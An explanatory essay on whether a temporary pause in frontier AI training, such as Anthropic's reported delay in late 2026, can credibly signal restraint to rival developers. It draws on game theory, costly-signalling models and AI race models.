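# Can a temporary development pause work as a credible signal between rival AI developers?

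## What a pause is and what it would have to tell a rival

A pause is a temporary, announced stop or delay in some part of frontier AI development, the work of building systems more capable than any that exist. The usual argument for a pause is safety, since the developer can use the time to improve its methods for controlling and securing its systems. A pause might also be useful as a signal to rival developers. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and none can be sure what the others would do if it slowed down. A developer that pauses first might show the others that it would accept mutual restraint, and learn from their response whether they would too.

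Suppose a company planned to begin a large training run in November but announces that it will wait until January, as Anthropic, the US maker of the Claude models, did on 30 November 2026. Its competitors know the new date and the company's stated reason, but not whether the run was ready to start, what the company's computers are doing in the meantime, or how the company would act if everyone else carried on. With only this information, they have to infer the company's intentions from the delay and decide whether to slow down themselves.

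### What a pause stops

Training a frontier model begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, setting the model tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, and rewarding it for completing them well. The developer releases the finished model to customers and also uses it internally to write code and run experiments for its successors. This internal use now affects the pace of the other stages. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the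 speed-up to help from AI.

A full pause would stop all three activities. A partial pause stops one while other development continues. Anthropic's pause was partial because it delayed the pretraining of one future model while the company kept selling its current models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to safety work. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, describes a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve later ones. The staff moves and the wait slow the other stages without stopping them.

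To a rival, the training stages that continue during a pause matter as much as the one that stops, because a developer can move its computers from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later training anyway. To an outsider, a routine break like this would look much the same as a real sacrifice.

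### How far apart the rivals are

Whether six weeks is a long time depends on how far apart the competitors are. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated when announcing the delay that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Outside measurements roughly agree. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, also in *The Epoch Brief*). When Epoch AI compared models that anyone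 can download with those that companies keep closed, a gap of eight points corresponded to about four months. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind the other two companies in October, and Anthropic's November release was about ten weeks ahead of the previous best. The conversion is rough, and a competitor can erase a lead of that size with one good release. A six-week delay would therefore use up a large part of any lead one US company has over another.

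The gap between US and Chinese models is wider and harder to measure. From 2023 to the end of 2025 it averaged seven months on Epoch AI's index, ranging from four to 14. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The estimates differ because CAISI included some tests that are not public and fixed its list of tests before it saw any results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap had closed almost completely, though it also warned that benchmarks are becoming less reliable. CAISI's method is harder to game, and its estimate is close to the most recent one, from October 2026, which covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3, from the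 Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well in that area as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

All these figures describe a period when US companies were going at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the more useful figure is the gap that would remain if those companies slowed down. Some Chinese capability is homegrown and some derives from US models, notably through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If US companies stopped advancing the frontier, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so they might not close the gap as fast as a simple count of months suggests.

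### Two games

The size of a lead affects what a pause costs. Whether the pause can move a rival depends on what the rival wants, and two small games from game theory separate the cases. In both, developers A and B choose once, at the same moment, between restraint and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, from 1 for the worst result to 4 for the best. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

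| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this structure in the usual argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), and disputes it.

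Exchange the 3s and the 4s and the result is the assurance game, which also goes by the names stag hunt and trust dilemma:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best when both hold back. But A still prefers to race if B races, since it gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Two developers that would both rather stop can therefore keep racing because each suspects the other will.

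Suppose A could prove beyond doubt that it will restrain itself. B would still race in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing gives it 4 and restraint 3, but would hold back in the assurance game, where racing gives it 3 and restraint 4. If B is unsure, let *p* be the probability it assigns to A holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's expected payoff is 2 + 2*p* from racing and 1 + 2*p* from restraint, so racing stays one point ahead whatever the value of *p*. In the assurance game, it is 2 + *p* from racing and 1 + 3*p* from restraint, so restraint is better once *p* passes one half. Different payoffs would shift this threshold. A signal works by raising *p*, so it can change B's choice in the assurance game but not in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma.

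Repetition complicates this because developers that compete repeatedly can punish a rival that took advantage last time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, notes that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. AI companies do compete repeatedly, releasing new models every few months. But a race that one side expects to win permanently is closer to a game played only once.

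Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states racing to build artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, are in an assurance game. They borrow two premises from those who want to race, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. On those premises, they argue, a race invites a pre-emptive attack and makes the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. Even if the winner kept control, the system would give a handful of people enough power to overturn that state's political order. They conclude that mutual restraint is better for states than racing.

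In one of their examples, the US government expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two disasters equally bad, so it builds. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back, even with the same values, and a believable Chinese pause might lower its estimate. The argument depends heavily on the danger of losing control. A government that saw almost no risk in winning could rank victory above mutual restraint, which would return it to the prisoner's dilemma.

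It is less clear whether competition between companies creates a problem of this kind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* treats both that and the problem's severity as open questions. It also shows that cooperation is easier to achieve in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because any change in payoffs or probabilities that rescues cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would also rescue it in the stag hunt, but not vice versa. The two sides may also have different payoffs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states, the frontrunner may pause from a position of strength while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap.

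Each developer knows its own preferences and has to guess the other's. A reciprocator is a developer or state that prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead while its rival holds back, as in the second table. A racer prefers to keep going whatever its rival does, as in the first. A would learn little by asking B which it is, because a racer gets 4 if A stops and 2 if A carries on, and so has good reason to pose as a reciprocator. "We would stop if you did" is cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false.

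A costly signal is an act that reveals something about the sender because some kinds of sender would lose too much by doing it. A pause could be one, since it gives up weeks in a contest where the leader may be only ten weeks ahead. It qualifies if reciprocators will accept that loss and racers will not.

### What a pause is for

A developer may pause to gain time for safety work, to reassure its rivals, or to test their intentions. A pause can gain that time without reassuring rivals or revealing their intentions.

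A pause gives a developer time whether or not anyone else believes its announcement. Anthropic said it delayed mainly to gain time to improve the security around its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). If the staff use the weeks well, the company's next model will be safer, even if every competitor dismisses the pause as a publicity stunt.

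To reassure rivals, a developer has to get them to notice the pause, believe it happened and read it as the act of a reciprocator. A safety motive can make that last part harder. A developer that stops because its security is not good enough might have stopped whatever its rivals were planning, so they learn more about its security than about how it would respond to their restraint. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) mixes motives in this way. It presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration that the company believes in the rules it wants for the whole industry. It also counts on a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff, customers and good press pushes other companies to copy responsible practices. This needs no trust between companies and could work even on racers, which might copy a practice to attract recruits. The essay asks for a slower pace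 but calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which a rival could fairly take as a limit on how much mutual restraint Anthropic has in mind.

Using a pause to test a rival's intentions depends on the rival's response. Gangwar reports that Anthropic wants other AI companies to delay as well, so by pausing it is at least implicitly asking whether they will. The response that would count is a comparable act of restraint that the rival makes because of the pause and would not have made anyway. A competitor that has just finished pretraining and has no new run due until spring can announce a six-week delay without giving anything up, and the company that paused first would learn nothing from it. Silence is ambiguous too, because a racer would ignore the pause, but so might a reciprocator that doubted it or was still deciding when the six weeks ran out.

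## Signalling theory: when a costly pause is credible

### How much trust restraint requires

A developer that prefers mutual restraint still has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. The trust threshold is the lowest probability of the rival holding back at which holding back is worth the risk for the developer. It depends on four payoffs. Let *a* be the developer's payoff when both hold back, *b* when it races and its rival holds back, *c* when both race, and *d* when it holds back and its rival races. A reciprocator prefers to match its rival's choice, so *a* is larger than *b*, and *c* is larger than *d*.

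Suppose the developer thinks its rival is a reciprocator with probability *q*, and expects a reciprocator to hold back and a racer to keep going. Restraint then has an expected payoff of *qa* + (1 − *q*)*d*, and racing has one of *qb* + (1 − *q*)*c*. Restraint is better if *q*(*a* − *b*), the expected gain from holding back alongside a reciprocator, exceeds (1 − *q*)(*c* − *d*), the expected loss from holding back against a racer. The two are equal at the threshold:

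*q*\* = (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*))

With *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0, the required confidence is 67%. It was 50% in the assurance game described earlier, which had the same payoffs except that stopping alone was worth 1 instead of 0. A developer that has a long lead or stops only briefly loses less by stopping alone, so it can act on weaker evidence about its rival. A government that thought losing the race would be ruinous would put *d* much lower, and at *d* = −6 it would need to be 89% sure.

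### Costs that differ between senders

Talk cannot raise a rival's estimate above the threshold if reciprocators and racers would say the same thing. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how an act can, using the example of job applicants. Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In the example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education does not raise productivity, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker a half, in effort as well as money.

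Now suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they get no education. More productive workers would spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so they get the 1.5 units. Employers then find that education predicts productivity, as they expected. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups in this way.

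The same reasoning gives a range of lengths at which a pause is credible. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a pause wins the rival's restraint if the rival believes it. That restraint is worth 2 to a reciprocator and 3 to a racer, which would use the time to get ahead. A reciprocator loses 0.2 for each week of the pause, while a racer loses 0.6 because it cares more about its place in the race. The table shows the net gain or loss for each, with a last column for a racer that loses only 0.25 a week.

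| Length of pause | Reciprocator, 0.2 a week | Racer, 0.6 a week | Racer, 0.25 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 weeks | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 weeks | 0 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| 12 weeks | −0.4 | −4.2 | 0 |

If pausing costs a racer 0.6 a week, it would bluff for up to 5 weeks, because a longer pause would cost it more than it gains from the rival's restraint. A reciprocator would pause for up to 10 weeks. A pause of more than 5 and up to 10 weeks is therefore a separating signal, which only reciprocators would send. Shorter pauses produce pooling, in which both types pause and the rival can't tell which it faces. If the racer's weekly cost falls to 0.25, it would bluff for up to 12 weeks. That is longer than any reciprocator would pause, so no length separates the two.

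In that last case, each week of the pause still costs the racer more than the reciprocator. In Spence's example, both kinds of worker get the same pay rise, so any difference in the cost of education leaves room for a requirement that separates them. A pause is harder to get right as a signal than a degree because the racer here gains one and a half times as much as the reciprocator from the rival's restraint, so a pause can separate them only if its weekly cost to the racer is more than one and a half times its weekly cost to the reciprocator.

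It also explains why a high cost is not enough. A ten-week pause costs the second racer 2.5, more than it costs the reciprocator, and still reveals nothing. Extra weeks also don't help once racers have dropped out. In the first case, a nine-week pause separates racers from reciprocators no better than a six-week one and costs the reciprocator another 0.6. Spence similarly found that raising the education requirement wasted effort without improving the sorting.

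A rival can see how long a pause lasts but has to guess how much the developer gives up, which depends on the developer's circumstances as well as its intentions. A racer with a long lead, or with plenty of other work for its computers, may give up very little in six weeks, while a reciprocator in a close race gives up a great deal. Spence noted that random variation of this sort stops employers from telling workers apart perfectly.

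He also described a case in which the signal fails even though costs differ in the right way. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, less productive workers would also take one unit, and the higher wage wouldn't justify three even for the more productive. A pause could have the same problem if rivals would notice it only when a developer cancelled a whole training run. If that meant pausing for 12 weeks in the illustrative example, no reciprocator would do it.

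The benefits of pausing can also weaken the signal, because better security, good press and easier recruitment offset part of the loss. If they were worth 0.6 a week to the racer, it would lose nothing by pausing and would do so for any length of time. Spence similarly warns that when education is very productive in itself, everyone acquires a lot of it. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on these benefits, but the more racers pause because of them, the less a pause reveals about who is a racer.

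In Spence's model, whether a signal works also depends on what the audience expects. Even with the same workers and the same costs, employers might demand so much education that no worker finds it worthwhile, and they would then see no evidence that could change their expectations. AI developers could get stuck in the same way. If rivals would only take a pause seriously if it lasted at least a year, reciprocators would have no reason to offer a six-week pause, and the rivals would never learn whether the shorter pause could have identified them.

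The audience can also hold different senders to different standards. Spence imagined men and women with the same abilities and education costs, and showed that employers could settle on requiring 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women, and that their experience would confirm both requirements. By the same logic, a US company and a Chinese company with identical intentions might have to pause for different lengths of time to persuade the same rival.

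Spence assumed that job applicants would not try to build a reputation for honest signalling, because they are numerous and each looks for work only rarely. Frontier developers are few and watch each other for years, so if a company resumed training early, its rivals would be less likely to believe its next announcement. This loss of credibility is a penalty that Spence left out, and it falls mostly on developers that expect to break their word.

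### How far a pause should change a rival's mind

Real pauses will seldom separate reciprocators from racers completely. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be either, and that all reciprocators and half of racers would pause. Out of 100 such developers, 50 reciprocators and 25 racers would pause. Two thirds of those that pause are reciprocators, so by Bayes's rule, a rival that sees a pause should raise its estimate that the developer is a reciprocator from 1/2 to 2/3.

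The rival's estimate now equals the threshold worked out above, so the rival has no reason to prefer restraint to racing. If only a quarter of racers would pause, the estimate would rise to 80%, which is enough. A more suspicious rival needs better evidence. If its estimate starts at 20%, a pause would raise it to only 33% if half of all racers would pause, and to two thirds only if no more than one in eight would.

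Not pausing is also evidence about a developer's type. If every reciprocator would pause, a developer that carries on must be a racer. But some reciprocators will be too nervous or too far behind to go first, so it would be a mistake to treat every company that keeps training as a racer. Suppose half of reciprocators and a quarter of racers pause. If an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either, seeing a pause raises the probability that it is a reciprocator to 2/3, while seeing no pause lowers it only to 40%.

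A second pause adds less evidence of a developer's intentions than the first if the same circumstances made both pauses easy. If a developer that intends to keep racing could bluff with a six-week pause in January, it can probably do so again in June, unless its position has changed.

### Four ways of paying

Spence's workers pay for their education before anyone hires them. A sender can also arrange to be penalised later, but only if it breaks its word. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called the first method sinking costs and the second tying hands. In his account, a state sinks costs by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. It ties its hands when its leader makes a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for abandoning. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist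 Thomas Schelling's work on US security commitments in the 1950s.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who does so is penalised only for breaking the commitment, whereas sunk costs are lost either way. The reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case, which Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle.

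A state in a crisis is tempted to look more willing to fight than it is, whereas a racer is tempted to look more willing to stop. A developer can tie its hands by making it expensive to resume, for example through a contract that requires it to pay a large sum if it starts training before a set date. The danger is that the rival carries on regardless, and the developer must either pay the penalty or fall behind for the rest of the pause. A pledge that lapses if the rival does not respond would limit that loss, but it would also give a racer an easy way out of the pause.

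Sunk costs and tied hands differ in two respects, when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that two yes-or-no properties give four combinations, and that earlier work had named only two. He called the others instalment costs and reducible costs. Here they are with an example of each from a pause:

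| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs: weeks of training already lost | Reducible costs: monitoring equipment that will be useful only if restraint lasts |
| **Paid later** | Instalment costs: the weeks of an announced pause still to come | Tied hands: a penalty for resuming early |

When a developer announces a six-week pause, it has borne almost none of the cost. The rest will come in instalments, and the rival has to estimate whether the developer will keep paying them. Quek distinguishes instalments that the sender cannot escape from those it might stop paying. A pause is normally the second kind, because the developer can restart its computers at any time. Quek argues that such signals may need some form of hand-tying to back them up. After three weeks, half the cost is sunk, so a rival that waits will have better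 evidence than one that must reply at once, but less of the pause left in which to respond.

Reducible costs, a less familiar kind, are ones the sender bears now and partly recovers if it follows through. One of Quek's examples is President Kennedy's evacuation of the families of US personnel from the base at Guantánamo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The evacuation made the threat to fight more believable because it reduced what the US stood to lose in a war, although it did not improve the chance of winning. A developer could similarly spend money now on things that make continued restraint cheaper. Monitoring equipment is a clear example because it is mostly wasted if the race resumes. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work is a weaker one because safety research is also valuable to a company that returns to full speed. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs were the only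 kind that improved credibility even when they were small.

Most real signals mix several mechanisms. Quek gives the example of a military base abroad, which a state pays once to build and then every year to maintain. A pause can likewise combine weeks already lost, weeks still to be lost, and a public promise about what happens afterwards. Looking at each part separately shows which ones a racer could get out of.

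*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test and evaluate models. It classes licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, and long-term verification and the accounting of AI chips in data centres as instalment costs. Reducible costs include investment in models that are easier to interpret. Most of these are policies for governments, though one of the report's three case studies covers how companies signal when they release language models. The classification helps identify possible signals, but it does not show that any of them would burden racers more than reciprocators.

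CSET's warnings about signals apply to a pause. The first lesson in its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* is that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries. A US board might see a delay as a serious sacrifice while officials in Beijing see it as an ordinary scheduling decision. Signals can also be unintentional, so a company that falls behind for technical reasons may appear to be showing restraint. A developer that opens its records to prove it has stopped may expose information it needs to protect.

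Other people's reactions can make an announcement costly even if the sender pays nothing to issue it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* gives a model in which businesses under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes when they expect two countries to cooperate. If those changes are costly enough, leaders who want to cooperate can reveal this simply by saying so. Something similar could happen if customers and chip suppliers changed their plans when they heard about a pause, but a six-week pause is probably too short for many of them to do so.

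### How large the first step should be

The leaders in Fearon's work want to show that they will fight. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how states can show that they will not take advantage of each other, which is closer to the purpose of a pause. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure one another if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the theory further in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

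Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe Kydd's model clearly in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states each choose whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and then choose again. Neither knows whether the other is a reciprocator or a racer. In the second round, a reciprocator gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only the other state does, while a racer gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if only the other state does. Either type gets 0 if neither state cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *s*, which sets how important that round is relative to the second.

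Suppose that reciprocators cooperate in the first round and racers do not, and let *t* be the probability that each state initially gives to the other being a reciprocator. The size of the first step has a limit in each direction:

- A reciprocator that cooperates gets 2*s* and then 2 if it meets another reciprocator, and −*s* and then 0 if it meets a racer. If it defects it gets *s* or 0, and nothing afterwards, because the other side takes it for a racer. When *t* is below one half, it will take the risk only if *s* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).
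- A racer that defects at once gets 2*s* from a reciprocator and 0 from another racer. If it pretends to be a reciprocator, it gets *s* and then 2 from betraying a reciprocator, or −*s* and then 0. It will not bother to pretend if *s* is at least 2*t*.

When trust is 25%, the stakes of the first step must be between 50% and 100% of the stakes of the later decision. Below that range, racers cooperate too, because a small sacrifice now gives them the chance of a larger betrayal later. Above it, reciprocators are too afraid to cooperate. When trust is 10%, the range is 20% to 25%.

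Kydd concluded that states which want only security can find suitable signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This is mathematically correct, since the lower limit on the size of the first step is always below the upper limit. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. At 1% trust, the first step would have to be worth between 2% and 2.04% of what comes later, and no developer could estimate a rival's stakes that precisely. Some steps also cannot be made small enough. If the shortest noticeable pause mattered as much as the later decision, taking the first step would require at least 25% trust.

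The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. While AI systems are far from giving anyone a decisive advantage, losing a few weeks matters little compared with what the winner might eventually gain, so a racer could join the pause and defect later. When a decisive advantage is close, a pause would reveal much more about a developer's intentions, but a reciprocator would also find it much more frightening.

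A developer can reduce the risk that its pause goes unanswered by pausing in small steps. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a scheme of this kind, called GRIT, in 1962, in which each side makes small, announced concessions. In the earlier example, a rival's restraint is worth 2 to a reciprocator and 3 to a racer. If a developer splits a six-week pause into single weeks and its rival answers each one with a sixth of its full restraint, a reciprocator gains 0.33 and gives up 0.2 each week, while a racer gains 0.5 and gives up 0.6. The racer still has no reason to pause, and the reciprocator loses only 0.2 before it finds out whether the rival will respond.

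This works only if the replies stay proportionate. If the first week encouraged a rival to stop altogether, a racer would gain 3 in exchange for 0.6. The rival also needs time between steps to notice, decide and respond, and six weeks may not allow more than one or two exchanges between companies, let alone governments.

### Intentions can change, and so can guesses about them

At most, a pause shows that a developer was willing to make that sacrifice at the time. The developer might become a racer later if its leadership changed, if a rival caught up or if a discovery suddenly brought victory within reach. In Kydd's model, each state's preferences stay the same from one round to the next. A developer's preferences depend on payoffs that shift from month to month, so a signal sent in December is weaker evidence of how it will behave in June.

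The credibility of a pause also depends on the sender's time horizon. Haynes found in *A Question of Costliness* that under some conditions shorter time horizons encourage a state to hedge, which undermines a benign state's ability to signal its intentions. A developer that expects the race to end within two years may hedge too, for example by pausing its largest training run while buying more chips for the next one. A rival would have trouble distinguishing this from the behaviour of a developer that is still racing.

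Uncertainty on both sides normally makes restraint harder, because each side worries about what kind of actor the other is and what the other thinks of it. Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty* (2020), identified an exception. On some issues, a state does not know what its counterpart would regard as cooperative. It then has little reason to fake its preferences, since it might fake the wrong ones, so it does what it wants and its behaviour reveals its preferences. They illustrate this with the Sino-Soviet split. Their later experiment, reported in *Mutual Uncertainty and Credible Communication*, supported the theory. Observers' beliefs became more accurate, but the observers were no more confident in them.

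The exception probably does not cover a pause in frontier training. Nearly every rival would recognise a pause as restraint, so a developer intent on racing would know to imitate it if it wanted to appear cooperative. Publishing a model's weights fits the exception better. One rival might see this as generous and another as reckless, so a developer unsure which view its audience holds has less to gain from pretending.

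It also matters whether the sender knows how others have read its pause. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish public misperceptions, which lead to eventual cooperation, from private ones, which can trap the two sides in conflict. A developer that learns its pause looked like a technical failure can explain itself or try again. If it never learns this, it may take the rival's lack of response as proof that the rival is a racer, and speed up, which the rival then sees.

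### Can rivals know each other's intentions?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether states can learn enough about one another to stop competing. Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser are among the more hopeful. According to Yoder and Haynes, both hold that a state can show peaceful intentions by cutting its military spending, passing up easy chances to expand or investing in weapons useful mainly for defence. These steps set an expansionist state back more than a peaceful one, because they take away its means of attack. Glaser adds that a state unsure of its rival's intentions may run less risk by trying to cooperate than by continuing an arms race that it knows will make both sides less secure.

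Jervis was more guarded about signals, observing that many could be bluffs, including Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba, and that one would therefore expect governments to discount them. Yet governments send them all the time. He also distinguished signals, which a sender can manipulate, from indices. Spence borrowed the distinction and used "index" for anything visible that the sender cannot change, including a person's past record. In these terms, a pause is a signal, and a developer's history of keeping or breaking promises is an index.

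Offensive realists, who think states must compete for power because no authority stands above them, reject the view that restraint can signal peaceful intent. They argue that restraint exposes peaceful and aggressive states equally to attack. A concession large enough to be informative is then too dangerous for a peaceful state to make, while aggressive states will also make any concession that is safe. Kydd replies with a model in which both kinds of state lose equally if a rival exploits them, but an aggressive state that shows restraint also gives up what it would gain by exploiting the rival. Peaceful states are therefore always somewhat more willing to take the risk, which leaves room for a signal, though very little when trust is low.

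Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, found another way for restraint to fail. In their model, neither state doubts the other's character, but each has a slightly imperfect estimate of whether the situation rewards attack. In AI terms, suppose two developers each estimate how dangerous it would be to win the race, and that below some level of danger racing is best whatever the other does. A developer whose estimate is just above that level thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is below the level, in which case the rival will race. With a trust threshold of 2/3, an even chance of restraint is too low, so the developer races. A developer with a slightly higher estimate can work this out and races too, and the same reasoning applies to each higher estimate until none is high enough for restraint. Talking beforehand often does not help.

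Yoder and Haynes answer that this result does not refute Kydd, because Acharya and Ramsay allow only cheap talk between the states, not costly signals. That is fair, but even a pause that proves a developer's good intentions may reveal little about how dangerous it thinks winning would be, unless the developer also publishes the evidence that led it to stop.

The hopeful view is also harder to apply to AI than to weapons. Jervis and Glaser rely on a distinction between forces that can attack and forces that can only defend. A large training run produces a general system with both offensive and defensive uses, so a developer has few ways to give up the threatening part and keep the rest. Improving the security of its model weights comes closest, since this protects the company without speeding up its next model, but a developer intent on racing would willingly do it too for the same reason.

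Yoder and Haynes fall between the two camps. They consider offensive realism incoherent as a description of rational states, because rational states would not ignore informative signals. But it may describe worried people more accurately, since participants in their laboratory version of Kydd's game cooperated less often than the model predicts.

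## Models of AI races: what a training pause costs and what else it could mean

A pause gives rivals information about a developer's position in the race as well as its intentions. A company that can stop for six weeks without much risk may be comfortably ahead, while one that stops because it has run short of chips is probably behind. Rivals that learn where the company stands may race harder or ease off, whether or not they think it is acting in good faith.

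### What knowing a rival's position does

Most formal work on this question builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its model, in which each team starts with a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much a team minds losing.

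Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s* (the chance of avoiding disaster), the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *g*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *g*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is how much less a safe loss is worth than a safe win. It will accept defeat as long as *s* is no more than *g*/*e*, so *g*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. When losing is worth nothing (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5. If a pause cut the lead to 0.2, the leader could choose a safety level of only 0.2 once the race resumed, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 80%. In this model, a pause by the leader makes the rest of the race more dangerous, while a pause by the laggard makes it safer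 by widening the lead.

The danger also depends on what the teams know when they choose. Here is the chance of disaster for two teams in three versions of the race:

| | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability between 0 and 1, loser gets nothing** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Capability between 0 and 2, loser gets nothing** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
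| **Capability between 0 and 1, loser gets half the prize** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in all three versions. But developers already know roughly how good their own systems are, so the effect of learning about a rival is the difference between the last two columns. Learning about a rival leaves the danger unchanged in the first version, raises it in the second and lowers it in the third. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits Armstrong and his colleagues with showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress is hazardous, but under their assumptions this is true only for some races.

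*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains more of the pattern by adding luck. In its model of states competing over military technology, the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to, and its advantage grows with the race's decisiveness, *m*. A state whose performance is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)). A performance lead of 0.2 gives it a 55% chance if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 10.

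Emery-Xu and his colleagues find that learning about a rival's capability has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. The second effect can outweigh the first only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does. They expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which fairly describes successive frontier models. If so, a pause that reveals capabilities could do harm in the race between leading US companies, which are only weeks apart.

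Overestimating a rival can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that uncertainty about Germany's progress pushed the United States to build the atomic bomb quickly, and that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail. A pause that shows a feared competitor is struggling may calm a race, even though it is not evidence of goodwill.

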